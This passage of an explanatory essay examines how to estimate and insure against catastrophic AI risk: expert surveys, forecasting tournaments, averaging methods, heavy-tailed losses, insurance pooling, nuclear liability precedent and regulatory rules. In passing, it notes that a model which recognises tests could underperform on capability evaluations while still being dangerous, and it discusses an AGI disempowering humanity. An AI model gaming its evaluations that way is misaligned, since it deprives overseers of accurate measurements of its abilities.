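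MIT FutureTech defines the highest severity level as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or outcomes such as a global collapse of democracy. On average, the experts gave this level a probability of at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. The table lists the five risks with the highest average severity. The last column gives estimates for a scenario in which companies and governments make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk.

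| Risk | Average probability of catastrophe by 2030 | 95% interval for the average | With pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapon design | 21.5% | 16.9% to 26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1% to 27.5% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 12.1% to 24.8% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 12.0% to 21.6% | 7% |
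| False information | 12.8% | 8.9% to 18.1% | 5% to 10% |

The intervals describe the uncertainty of the average, not the range of opinions, so they make the experts look more united than they were. For dangerous capabilities, the standard error is about 2.4 percentage points, so with 34 to 163 raters, individual answers must have had a standard deviation of roughly 14 to 31 points. Saeri and colleagues report that disagreement was greatest in this part of the scale, especially for risks without historical base rates.

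The survey did not ask for the chance that at least one of the 18 risks leads to catastrophe, and the separate figures can't simply be combined to find it. If each risk had a 10% chance and they were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. If all the catastrophes came from one shared cause, it could be as low as 21.5%, the highest figure for any single risk. Saeri and colleagues think the outcomes are probably correlated and warn against reading the figures as a high chance of at least one catastrophe.

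A catastrophe in this survey also need not be a single event. The question covers harm over five years, so an expert could reasonably count $20 billion of fraud a year as catastrophic, even if no single theft was large. During pilot testing, the researchers raised the financial threshold from $10 billion because some of the risks already cost more than that annually. In a comment on a summary of the study by Slattery (2026), *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI*, a reader, Vasco Grilo, asked how much the probabilities would change if they covered all causes and not only AI. If they would hardly change, the experts may have been rating the general risk of cyberattacks or inequality rather than the part that AI adds.

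The panel may also overrepresent people who worry about AI. Such people are more likely to become experts on its risks and to answer a survey about them. Of the 826 people whose invitations the researchers could track, only 163 completed the survey. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their experts have no record of accurate forecasts, and that in earlier research domain experts often gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than practised forecasters did.

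### How forecasters have fared

Forecasting tournaments are meant to supply that record. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, 80 experts and 89 superforecasters (people who had done exceptionally well in earlier contests) spent months trying to change each other's minds, with little success. The median expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

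The institute later checked the questions that had come due. The two groups were about equally accurate overall, and both had underestimated AI progress. The superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance, and the experts 8.6%, of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did that July. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports a similar result from an earlier experiment by the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt. Experts and superforecasters predicted AI's scores on benchmarks from 2021 to 2023, and scores on the mathematics test MATH were higher than they had expected, in "the far right tail of their predicted distributions".

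Forecasters who underestimated AI progress did not necessarily underestimate harm, since a person can expect both fast progress and good safeguards. The institute found almost no relationship between a forecaster's accuracy on the short-term questions and their long-term view of the risk. There is little prospect of testing the long-term forecasts, because extinction would leave nobody to score them and even decades of survival would hardly favour one group's forecast over the other's. Spread evenly over 78 years, the experts' 3% is about 0.04% a year and the superforecasters' 0.38% is about 0.005%.

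Estimates differ far more than those two medians do. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI at 99%, with Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, who considers it effectively zero. Some of the apparent disagreement arises because people have different events and deadlines in mind.

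| Who | Event | Deadline | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saeri and colleagues' panel, average for the highest-rated risk | more than 1 million deaths, $100 billion in losses or equivalent | 2030 | 21.5% |
| Forecasting tournaments, as Saeri and colleagues cite them | a catastrophe on the scale of 800 million deaths | 2030 | 0.01% to 0.35% |
| Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, median expert | at least 50 deaths or $100 billion | 2050 | 62% |
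| Persuasion Tournament, median superforecaster | human extinction | 2100 | 0.38% |
| Persuasion Tournament, median expert | human extinction | 2100 | 3% |
| LeCun | existential catastrophe | none given | effectively zero |
| Yampolskiy | existential catastrophe | none given | 99% |

The last two rows concern the same event, so differences in definition cannot explain the gap between them. The 2025 survey found that the AI experts who knew least about the basic concepts of AI safety were the least worried. They may worry less because they don't know the arguments, but it is just as plausible that researchers who find the arguments unconvincing have little reason to study them.

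### Averaging estimates that span orders of magnitude

Anyone who needs a single number has to combine the experts' estimates, and the method can matter more than the estimates themselves. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment by AI within a century was 5%, and the mean was 14.4%. The gap widens as estimates spread out. If five equally credible advisers put the annual probability of some catastrophe at 10%, 1%, 0.1%, 0.01% and 0.001%, the arithmetic mean is about 2.2%, while the median and the geometric mean (the fifth root of the product) are both 0.1%.

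| Estimates | Mean | Median | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| The five above | 2.2% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Highest estimate raised from 10% to 50% | 10.2% | 0.1% | 0.14% |
| Lowest estimate cut from 0.001% to 1 in 10 billion | 2.2% | 0.1% | 0.01% |

The highest of the five estimates supplies 90% of the mean. The geometric mean is more sensitive to low estimates, and it drops tenfold if the most relaxed adviser lowers theirs far enough. A probability cannot exceed one, so the mean is always finite, but one adviser can dominate it much as one large loss dominates a heavy-tailed total. If 99 people say 0.1% and one says 99%, the mean is 1.1%, about eleven times the estimate nearly everyone gave.

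If the estimates are equally credible, the mean is still the right choice for a decision that depends on expected loss. Suppose there are five boxes of balls, and the share of black balls in each box equals one of the five estimates. A ball drawn at random from a randomly chosen box has a 2.2% chance of being black, which is the mean of the estimates. The median, 0.1%, only describes a typical box.

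History can help here more than it can with small probabilities in general, because quiet years count most against the estimates that set the mean. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is 35% if the annual probability is 10%, and over 90% under each of the other four estimates. After ten quiet years, an analyst who began with equal trust in all five should trust the highest one much less, and the mean falls from 2.2% to 1.1%. (That assumes a constant probability, which is doubtful for AI.)

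*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, a health economist's entry in a 2022 essay contest, drew the opposite lesson from spread-out estimates. It surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk about six steps from the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's model of a catastrophe from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that roughly matches people at most tasks.

| Step, given the ones before | Average of all 42 | Average of 14 self-described experts |
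|---|---|---|
| Strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than attractive misaligned ones | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| Nobody deliberately tells the AGI to cause a catastrophe | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| Some inputs give it the power to do great damage | 85.1% | 85.9% |
| It goes on to disempower nearly all of humanity for good | 57.0% | 75.9% |
| That amounts to an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
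| Product of the six | 18.7% | 29.6% |
| Overall probability, when asked directly | 23.2% | 39.1% |

The essayist then simulated 5,000 forecasts, each made by picking a random respondent's answer for each of the six steps and multiplying the answers together. One very low answer makes the whole product small, and high answers for the other steps cannot offset it, since even multiplying by 100% leaves the product unchanged. About half of the simulated forecasts were below 3%, while about 5% were at 50% or more. Their geometric mean was 1.6%, which the essay presents as the community's best guess.

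The drop from 18.7% to 1.6% comes entirely from taking a geometric mean, not from the simulation. When the answers to each step are drawn independently, the mean of the products equals the product of the means, so the 5,000 forecasts still average about 18.7%. The essay concedes that the simple mean and the median are both higher than 1.6%. It also concedes that readers could dispute whether 1.6% is a fair betting price, and the argument about the boxes implies that it is not.

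The essay's method comes from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no alien civilisations. The essay illustrates the method with a coin toss in which God makes 10 billion civilisations on heads and none besides ours on tails. The average is 5 billion, but there is a 50% chance that we are alone, because the average of a count does not determine the chance that the count is zero. For AI, however, the uncertain quantity is already a probability. If a coin toss decides whether catastrophe is certain or impossible, the chance of catastrophe is 50%, which is the ordinary mean of 100% and 0%, whereas their geometric mean is zero.

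Multiplying average answers also ignores the correlation between each person's answers. Suppose half of a group gives 90% for each of three steps and the other half gives 10%. Each step averages 50%, so multiplying the averages gives 12.5%. But the pessimists' own answers imply a 73% chance and the optimists' imply 0.1%, which average about 37%. In the survey, respondents' direct answers averaged 23.2%, somewhat above the 18.7% from multiplying the averages. Correlated views would explain the difference, although badly worded questions might too.

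The geometric mean is also fragile, because it becomes zero if anyone answers 0%. The essayist changed such answers to 1% to convert probabilities into odds. Using 0.01% instead for a single answer would lower the 1.6% by about a tenth and leave the 18.7% almost unchanged.

Geometric averaging is easier to justify when many people answer one question from the same evidence and differ mostly by chance. On the forecasting site Metaculus, pooled forecasts have tended to score better with a geometric mean of the odds than with a plain mean. The choice for AI depends on why the estimates differ. If LeCun and Yampolskiy were making random errors around a shared view, their extreme estimates should carry little weight. If, as seems more likely, each is working from a different theory and either could be right, the plain mean is appropriate, and the weight given to Yampolskiy's theory largely determines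 the answer.

The essay's practical advice still holds despite the objection to its headline. When a few high-risk possibilities account for most of the mean, research that confirms one or rules it out is more useful than a slightly better average. The essay singles out the question of whether people could contain a misbehaving AGI, and the self-described experts also differed most from everyone else on that question.

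Uncertainty about severity has the same effect on expected loss. In the example of AI failures with capped losses, the mean loss was $9.3 million at a tail exponent of 1.1 and $155 million at 0.8. An analyst who considers the two exponents equally likely should use the average, $82 million, 94% of which comes from the heavier tail. Even if the analyst gives the heavier tail a one-in-ten chance, it accounts for about 65% of the expected loss.

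## Insurance, regulation and the use of expected loss

An insurer bases its price on an estimate of the average loss. For ordinary risks, such as car accidents, it pools many policies, so the average claim barely changes from year to year and the insurer can charge slightly more than the expected loss. Without a stable average, the insurer cannot set a price this way, and adding customers may make its position worse.

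### When pooling makes things worse

Suppose 100 companies each suffer one AI failure a year. Each failure costs at least $10,000, and losses above that minimum follow a power law. Each company can pay for its own failure, or all 100 can split the total equally. The table shows how much money each company would need under either arrangement to cover its bill in 999 years out of 1,000.

| Tail exponent | Paying alone | Sharing with 99 others |
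|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | $1 million | about $250,000 |
| 1 | $10 million | about $10.1 million |
| 0.8 | $56 million | about $180 million |
| 0.65 | $410 million | about $4.9 billion |

At a tail exponent of 1.5, sharing the risk cuts the required money by three quarters. At 0.65, in the middle of the range that Eling and co-authors found for cyber losses, sharing it multiplies the required money by 12.

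For a company's share to exceed some large sum x, one member usually has to lose more than 100x. Each member is 100^α times less likely to lose that much than to lose x, but any of the 100 members could. Pooling therefore multiplies the chance that a company pays more than x by 100^(1−α), which is greater than one when α is below one.

Chen, Embrechts and Wang (2022), in *An unexpected stochastic dominance*, proved that if independent losses come from one Pareto distribution with α of one or less, a pooled share is more likely than a single loss to exceed any sum above the minimum loss, not only a large one. The result extends to losses that occur only when a rare event, such as an earthquake, triggers them. They also proved that it can never hold for identically distributed losses with a finite mean, except in the trivial case where every member always loses the same amount. *Diversification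 and Stochastic Dominance* (2025) describes an extension to infinite-mean Pareto losses with different distributions.

Doubling the number of policies doubles an insurer's premiums, but at α = 0.8 it multiplies typical total claims by about 2.4. This is why *Underwriting the Agent Economy* warns that, when losses can dwarf the rest of an insurer's book of policies, "adding policies adds exposure to catastrophe faster than it adds premium".

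Insurers normally pass some of their risk to other insurers, but this doesn't help when the mean loss is infinite. In a market model that *Infinite-mean models in risk management* reviews, insurers with such risks may swap whole positions but never share them. The risk measures used in capital rules also have problems. Expected shortfall averages the worst losses, so it is infinite whenever the mean is. Value at risk, the loss that a company will exceed only with some small stated probability, stays finite but doesn't measure how far losses could exceed it.

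### Where private cover stops

Real insurers limit what they pay on each policy, and a low enough limit makes even losses with an infinite mean insurable. If the losses in the example have an exponent of 0.8 and the insurer pays at most $10 million per claim, the average claim is about $159,000. The total for 10,000 independent claims is then about $1.6 billion, with a standard deviation of 5% of that total.

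That calculation requires the claims to be independent. Taleb (2008), in *Errors, Robustness, and The Fourth Quadrant*, noted that the maximum total of many capped claims can be so large that the caps hardly matter. If a flaw in one widely used AI model pushed all 10,000 policies to their limit, the claims would total $100 billion. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* therefore advises insurers to exclude losses that start with the supplier of the underlying model, at least for now. To enforce such an exclusion, an investigator might have to rerun the customer's prompts on the model alone to see whether the model or the customer's own software had failed, which is impossible without logs.

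The study predicts that private insurers will offer limited cover for AI catastrophes that cost less than about $50 billion, such as a repeat of the CrowdStrike outage, and almost none for larger ones. The $50 billion figure is a judgement about how much capital insurers can put at risk. It was not derived from a fitted distribution, and the tail of the distribution need not change at that point.

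Insurers' mistakes can also make a catastrophe larger. The study estimates that the 11 September attacks cost about $150 billion in 2026 dollars, including about $56 billion from direct loss of life and property. Most of the rest came from consumers' fear, but insurers also withdrew terrorism cover, which grounded airlines and halted construction projects until the US government stepped in. Something similar could happen with AI, because insurers are already exposed to risks they have not priced. As of March 2026, over 90% of their exposure to AI agents was in policies that did not explicitly include or exclude AI.

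### The nuclear precedent

Nuclear power seems to show that insurers can price a risk accurately without a long loss record. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, nuclear insurers had very little data, yet their pricing was "remarkably accurate at least as early as the 1970s". The study does not explain why, and the tail of nuclear losses does not look any easier to price than the tail for AI. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* cites an estimate of 0.6 to 0.7 for the tail exponent of losses from nuclear accidents.

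A likely explanation is that private insurers did not have to price the most extreme losses. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, they covered the first $60 million of a plant's liability to the public, and the US government covered the next $500 million. Today insurers cover roughly the first $500 million. Reactor operators together cover about $13 billion more, which they would pay only after an accident, and the government is responsible for anything beyond that.

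An insurer needs to know much less if it covers only a limited first layer of losses. Suppose an accident costs at least $10 million and the exponent could be anywhere from 0.6 to 1.1.

| Who pays | Average cost per accident at α = 1.1 | At α = 0.6 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurer, up to $500 million | $42 million | $105 million | 2.5 |
| Everyone, up to $1 trillion | $78 million | $2.5 billion | 32 |

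An insurer that knew roughly how often accidents happen could set a tolerable price for its own capped layer of losses without knowing whether the mean loss was infinite. The Three Mile Island accident of 1979 cost the liability insurers about $71 million, well within their limit.

Engineers could also list most of the ways a reactor might fail, and the law directed claims to the plant's operator, so insurers did not have to guess whom a court would blame. The study attributes much of nuclear insurance's later success to the industry's own inspection body and its mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. Both were founded after the Three Mile Island accident, so neither can explain why prices were accurate in the 1970s.

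According to the study, the Price-Anderson system has also earned the government a modest profit. This is weak evidence that the price is correct, because a state that insures a very rare event should expect to profit in almost every decade. The Japanese government estimated in 2016 that the Fukushima accident would cost about $190 billion, roughly 14 times what American insurers and operators would pay between them.

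Legislators could copy the layers for AI, and the study sketches a similar arrangement. The engineering conditions are harder to copy, because no such list of failures exists for frontier AI. A flaw in a shared model could also make the systems that use it fail on the same day, whereas an accident at one reactor does not make others fail.

### The dismal theorem

A government can't decline a risk the way an insurer can. It often decides on safety rules by comparing expected costs with expected benefits. The economist Martin Weitzman (2009) argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* that fat-tailed uncertainty can break this comparison, a result he called the dismal theorem.

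The argument starts from the idea that an extra dollar is worth more to people who have less. In a standard formula, its value is proportional to consumption to the power −η. If η is 2, a tenfold fall in consumption makes an extra dollar 100 times as valuable. Suppose the logarithm of future consumption follows a bell curve, but analysts must estimate its spread from limited data. Averaging over all the spreads that fit the data gives a Student's t distribution, which has power-law tails.

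If the tail exponent of that distribution is three, a hundredfold fall in consumption is eight times less likely than a tenfold fall, but it makes an extra dollar 100 times as valuable as the tenfold fall does. A ten-thousandfold fall is eight times less likely again, and makes the dollar another 10,000 times as valuable. Larger falls contribute more and more without limit, so the expected value of an extra dollar in the future is infinite. The same happens with any tail exponent, because the value of a dollar rises exponentially while the probability falls only as a power. Taken literally, this result implies that society should give up nearly everything today to have a little more in the worst possible future.

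The infinity in Weitzman's model has a different source from that of a power law with α below one. People in the model already cannot lose more than they have, so capping the monetary loss would not remove it. Weitzman removed it by setting a minimum level of consumption, based on how much people would pay to stay alive. The answer then depends on that minimum, and he thought nobody knows what it should be for civilisation as a whole.

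William Nordhaus replied in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011) that Weitzman's theorem holds only under special conditions. The harm from falling consumption must grow without limit as consumption approaches zero, and the probability of getting close to zero must shrink slowly. People with such preferences would give up almost all their income to remove a minuscule risk of being hit by an asteroid, which real people don't do. In Nordhaus's own climate model, catastrophe occurred only when the climate was very sensitive, damages were very steep and governments failed to respond. Weitzman answered that his argument didn't depend on the expected loss being infinite, because the size of a finite expected loss still depends on assumptions about extremes that are nearly impossible to check.

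Weitzman included runaway computer systems in a short list of risks that might compare with climate change, though he thought climate change was more serious. Nordhaus's objection about preferences applies equally to AI. His point about governments has less force, because they have decades to respond to warming but might have only weeks to respond to an engineered epidemic.

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones treats the loss from extinction as finite rather than infinite. In one example, AI raises economic growth to 10% a year but brings a 1% annual risk of extinction, and a year of life is initially worth six times a year's consumption. The best policy depends on η, which measures how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. If η is 1, the best policy is to use the AI for 40 years, with a 33% chance of extinction over that time. If η is 2,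 it is to stop after about four and a half years, with a total risk of about 4%. So even when the probability is known and the loss is finite, the acceptable risk depends heavily on a parameter that economists dispute.

### Taleb's four quadrants

Taleb responds to unreliable averages by asking which decisions need them. He separates decisions that depend only on whether an event happens, such as a bet on an election, from those that also depend on its size, such as insurance, climate policy and preparation for epidemics. He also classifies decisions by whether the randomness is mild or wild, and counts any power-law tail as wild.

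| | Only whether it happens matters | Its size matters too |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | First quadrant: does a new model answer more customer questions correctly than the old one? | Second quadrant: how much will a chatbot's mistaken refunds cost next year? |
| Wild | Third quadrant: a fixed-stake bet on whether an AI incident will cost over $1 billion by 2030 | Fourth quadrant: how much capital to hold against AI-assisted cyberattacks, or how much to spend on preventing an engineered epidemic |

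Taleb regards statistical forecasts as safe or fairly safe in the first three quadrants and dangerous in the fourth. The actuary Alan Mills concluded in *Should Actuaries Get Another Job?* (2010) that most actuarial work supports decisions in the fourth. One of his examples of an inaccurate long-term forecast is the US health programme Medicare, which cost 7.39 times as much in 1990 as its planners had originally projected.

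In the third quadrant, a gambler who gets the probability wrong loses no more than the stake, so a yes-or-no bet is safe only if the stake is small. Permanent loss of control looks like a third-quadrant event because it would have essentially one size, and Taleb's own table lists "life/death" among the yes-or-no decisions. But the stake is very large, and if the estimated probability is 100 times too low, so is the estimate of expected deaths. Taleb makes the related point that a 5% error rate is acceptable for a harmless medicine but not for Russian roulette.

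Taleb's advice for the fourth quadrant is to change the exposure, since nobody can change the distribution. A policy limit reduces an insurer's exposure but not society's, because victims or taxpayers bear whatever the insurer doesn't pay. Other limits reduce the harm itself, such as a cap on what an AI agent can spend without approval or a rule that DNA manufacturers screen orders for dangerous sequences.

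### Rules that do without an expected loss

Regulators and companies already use several rules that do not require a mean. Each still needs some knowledge of the tail.

| Rule | What its users need to know about the tail | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | which abilities could lead to very large harm | tests may miss the ability |
| Limits on the probability of a stated harm | how often losses exceed one size | no account of how far they exceed it |
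| Precaution | that catastrophe is possible | no guide to how much caution is enough |
| Liability | little in advance | companies cannot pay for the largest losses |
| State backstops | little in order to pay, a great deal in order to charge a fair fee | weaker incentives to prevent harm |

With a capability threshold, a developer promises stronger safeguards once tests show that a model can do something dangerous. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, requires safeguards before release if a model could amplify existing routes to severe harm. Thresholds replace a forecast of losses with a measurement that developers can repeat for each model. Somebody still has to judge which abilities deserve a threshold, and a model that recognises tests could score below the threshold and still be dangerous.

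Regulators of dangerous industrial sites have long set limits on the probability of accidents. Britain's Health and Safety Executive treats an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if it is likelier than 1 in 5,000 a year. A Dutch guideline is stricter for large accidents. It limits the yearly frequency of killing N or more people to 1 in 1,000 divided by N squared, which is 1 in 2.5 million for 50 or more deaths. The Dutch limit is a power law with an exponent of two, so a site that stays within it has a finite expected death toll.

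Neither limit could be checked for AI by waiting. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that the British limit had been met would take 15,000 years without such an accident. Operators of chemical plants rely on models of how equipment fails, and AI developers would need something equally credible. A limit at one size of loss also doesn't restrict how losses are distributed above that size, so a regulator who capped only the probability of a $1 billion loss would treat a tail with a finite mean and one with an infinite mean alike.

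Precaution requires the least information. Under its strong form, a developer may not proceed until it has shown that a catastrophe will not happen. Almost any technology could conceivably cause a catastrophe, so this rule can forbid nearly everything. Delay also does harm, for example by making medicines arrive later. In 2014, Taleb and several colleagues proposed limiting precaution to irreversible harms that could spread worldwide, which would include an engineered epidemic but not a faulty refund policy. *Algorithmic Black Swans* (Kolt, 2023) proposes a more flexible form of preparation, in which regulators anticipate large-scale harms and experiment with different responses.

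Kolt argues that market forces are unlikely to deal with such harms, because AI companies do not bear the cost of damage spread across society. Liability would make them bear it, but only up to the value of their assets. In the earlier example of AI failures with losses capped at $100 trillion, a developer with $10 billion in assets would pay about 99% of the expected loss if the tail exponent is 1.5, but only 14% if it is 0.8. Liability therefore gives developers a weaker incentive when the tail is heavier. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil, a co-author of the insurance study, has proposed larger punitive damages for near misses, so that companies pay in advance for catastrophes whose damages they could not cover. To set those punitive damages, a court would have to estimate the expected loss.

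A state backstop pays what companies and insurers cannot. The insurance study finds evidence that the US terrorism backstop, which it calls a straight subsidy, has made companies less careful. It suggests that a government could require security measures or charge fees in return for covering AI, and a fair fee depends on the tail of the loss distribution. The study also proposes a mutual owned by the leading AI companies. If the companies' losses had an infinite mean, sharing them would not reduce any company's risk. Even with a finite mean, sharing would help little if the companies were exposed to the same flaw. The case for a mutual therefore depends on its members inspecting one another, as reactor operators do.

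### Why compute it anyway

Taleb argued in *Report on the Effectiveness and Possible Side Effects*, his testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives, that an unreliable risk estimate is worse than none, because it encourages people to take more risk even when they know it is poor. He cited an experiment in which German judges rolled dice before choosing a sentence, and those who rolled high numbers gave sentences about 50% longer than those who rolled low ones. He recommended simple rules that don't use probabilities, and making decision-makers bear the consequences of their own mistakes.

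However, a regulator who refuses to estimate an expected loss still acts as if the loss had some value. Requiring a safeguard that costs $100 million a year against an event that would cost $1 trillion makes sense on cost grounds only if the safeguard lowers the event's annual probability by at least 1 in 10,000. Writing that figure down lets others dispute it. Similarly, Mills suggests that actuaries, who often have to supply a single number, use power laws to test how much their answer changes with the exponent, and tell clients plainly how little the forecast can be trusted.

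Some comparisons of risk do not need a finite mean. A safeguard that halves the frequency of failures makes losses of every size less likely, so it reduces risk whatever the exponent. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* proposes a general version of this idea, in which an analyst compares two risks at each level of probability and adds up the differences. That sum can be finite even when both means are infinite. But it may be infinite or undefined for a safety measure that makes small failures rarer and large ones more likely, so the method cannot settle every case.

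Deciding whether a safeguard is worth its price requires an estimate of the losses it would prevent, but a lower bound is sometimes enough. Suppose ten failures a year cost at least $1 million each, a safeguard would prevent half of them, and an analyst counts every loss above $1 billion as $1 billion. The safeguard then saves about $15 million a year if the tail exponent is 1.5, $30 million if it is 1.1 and $80 million if it is 0.8. If the safeguard costs $10 million a year, it is worth buying in all three cases, and the analyst can conclude this without estimating the probability of a trillion-dollar loss.

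If the safeguard costs $60 million, it still pays for itself at an exponent of 0.8, but at 1.1 it saves only $55 million even with every possible loss counted in full, so the decision now depends on the exponent. About 100 incidents with recorded losses above $1 million would give an estimate with a standard error of roughly 0.1, usually enough to tell 0.8 from 1.1 if the power law holds. The insurance study recommends compulsory disclosure of severe AI incidents. For a decision like this one, a register of those incidents would be more useful than a more elaborate model of the tail.
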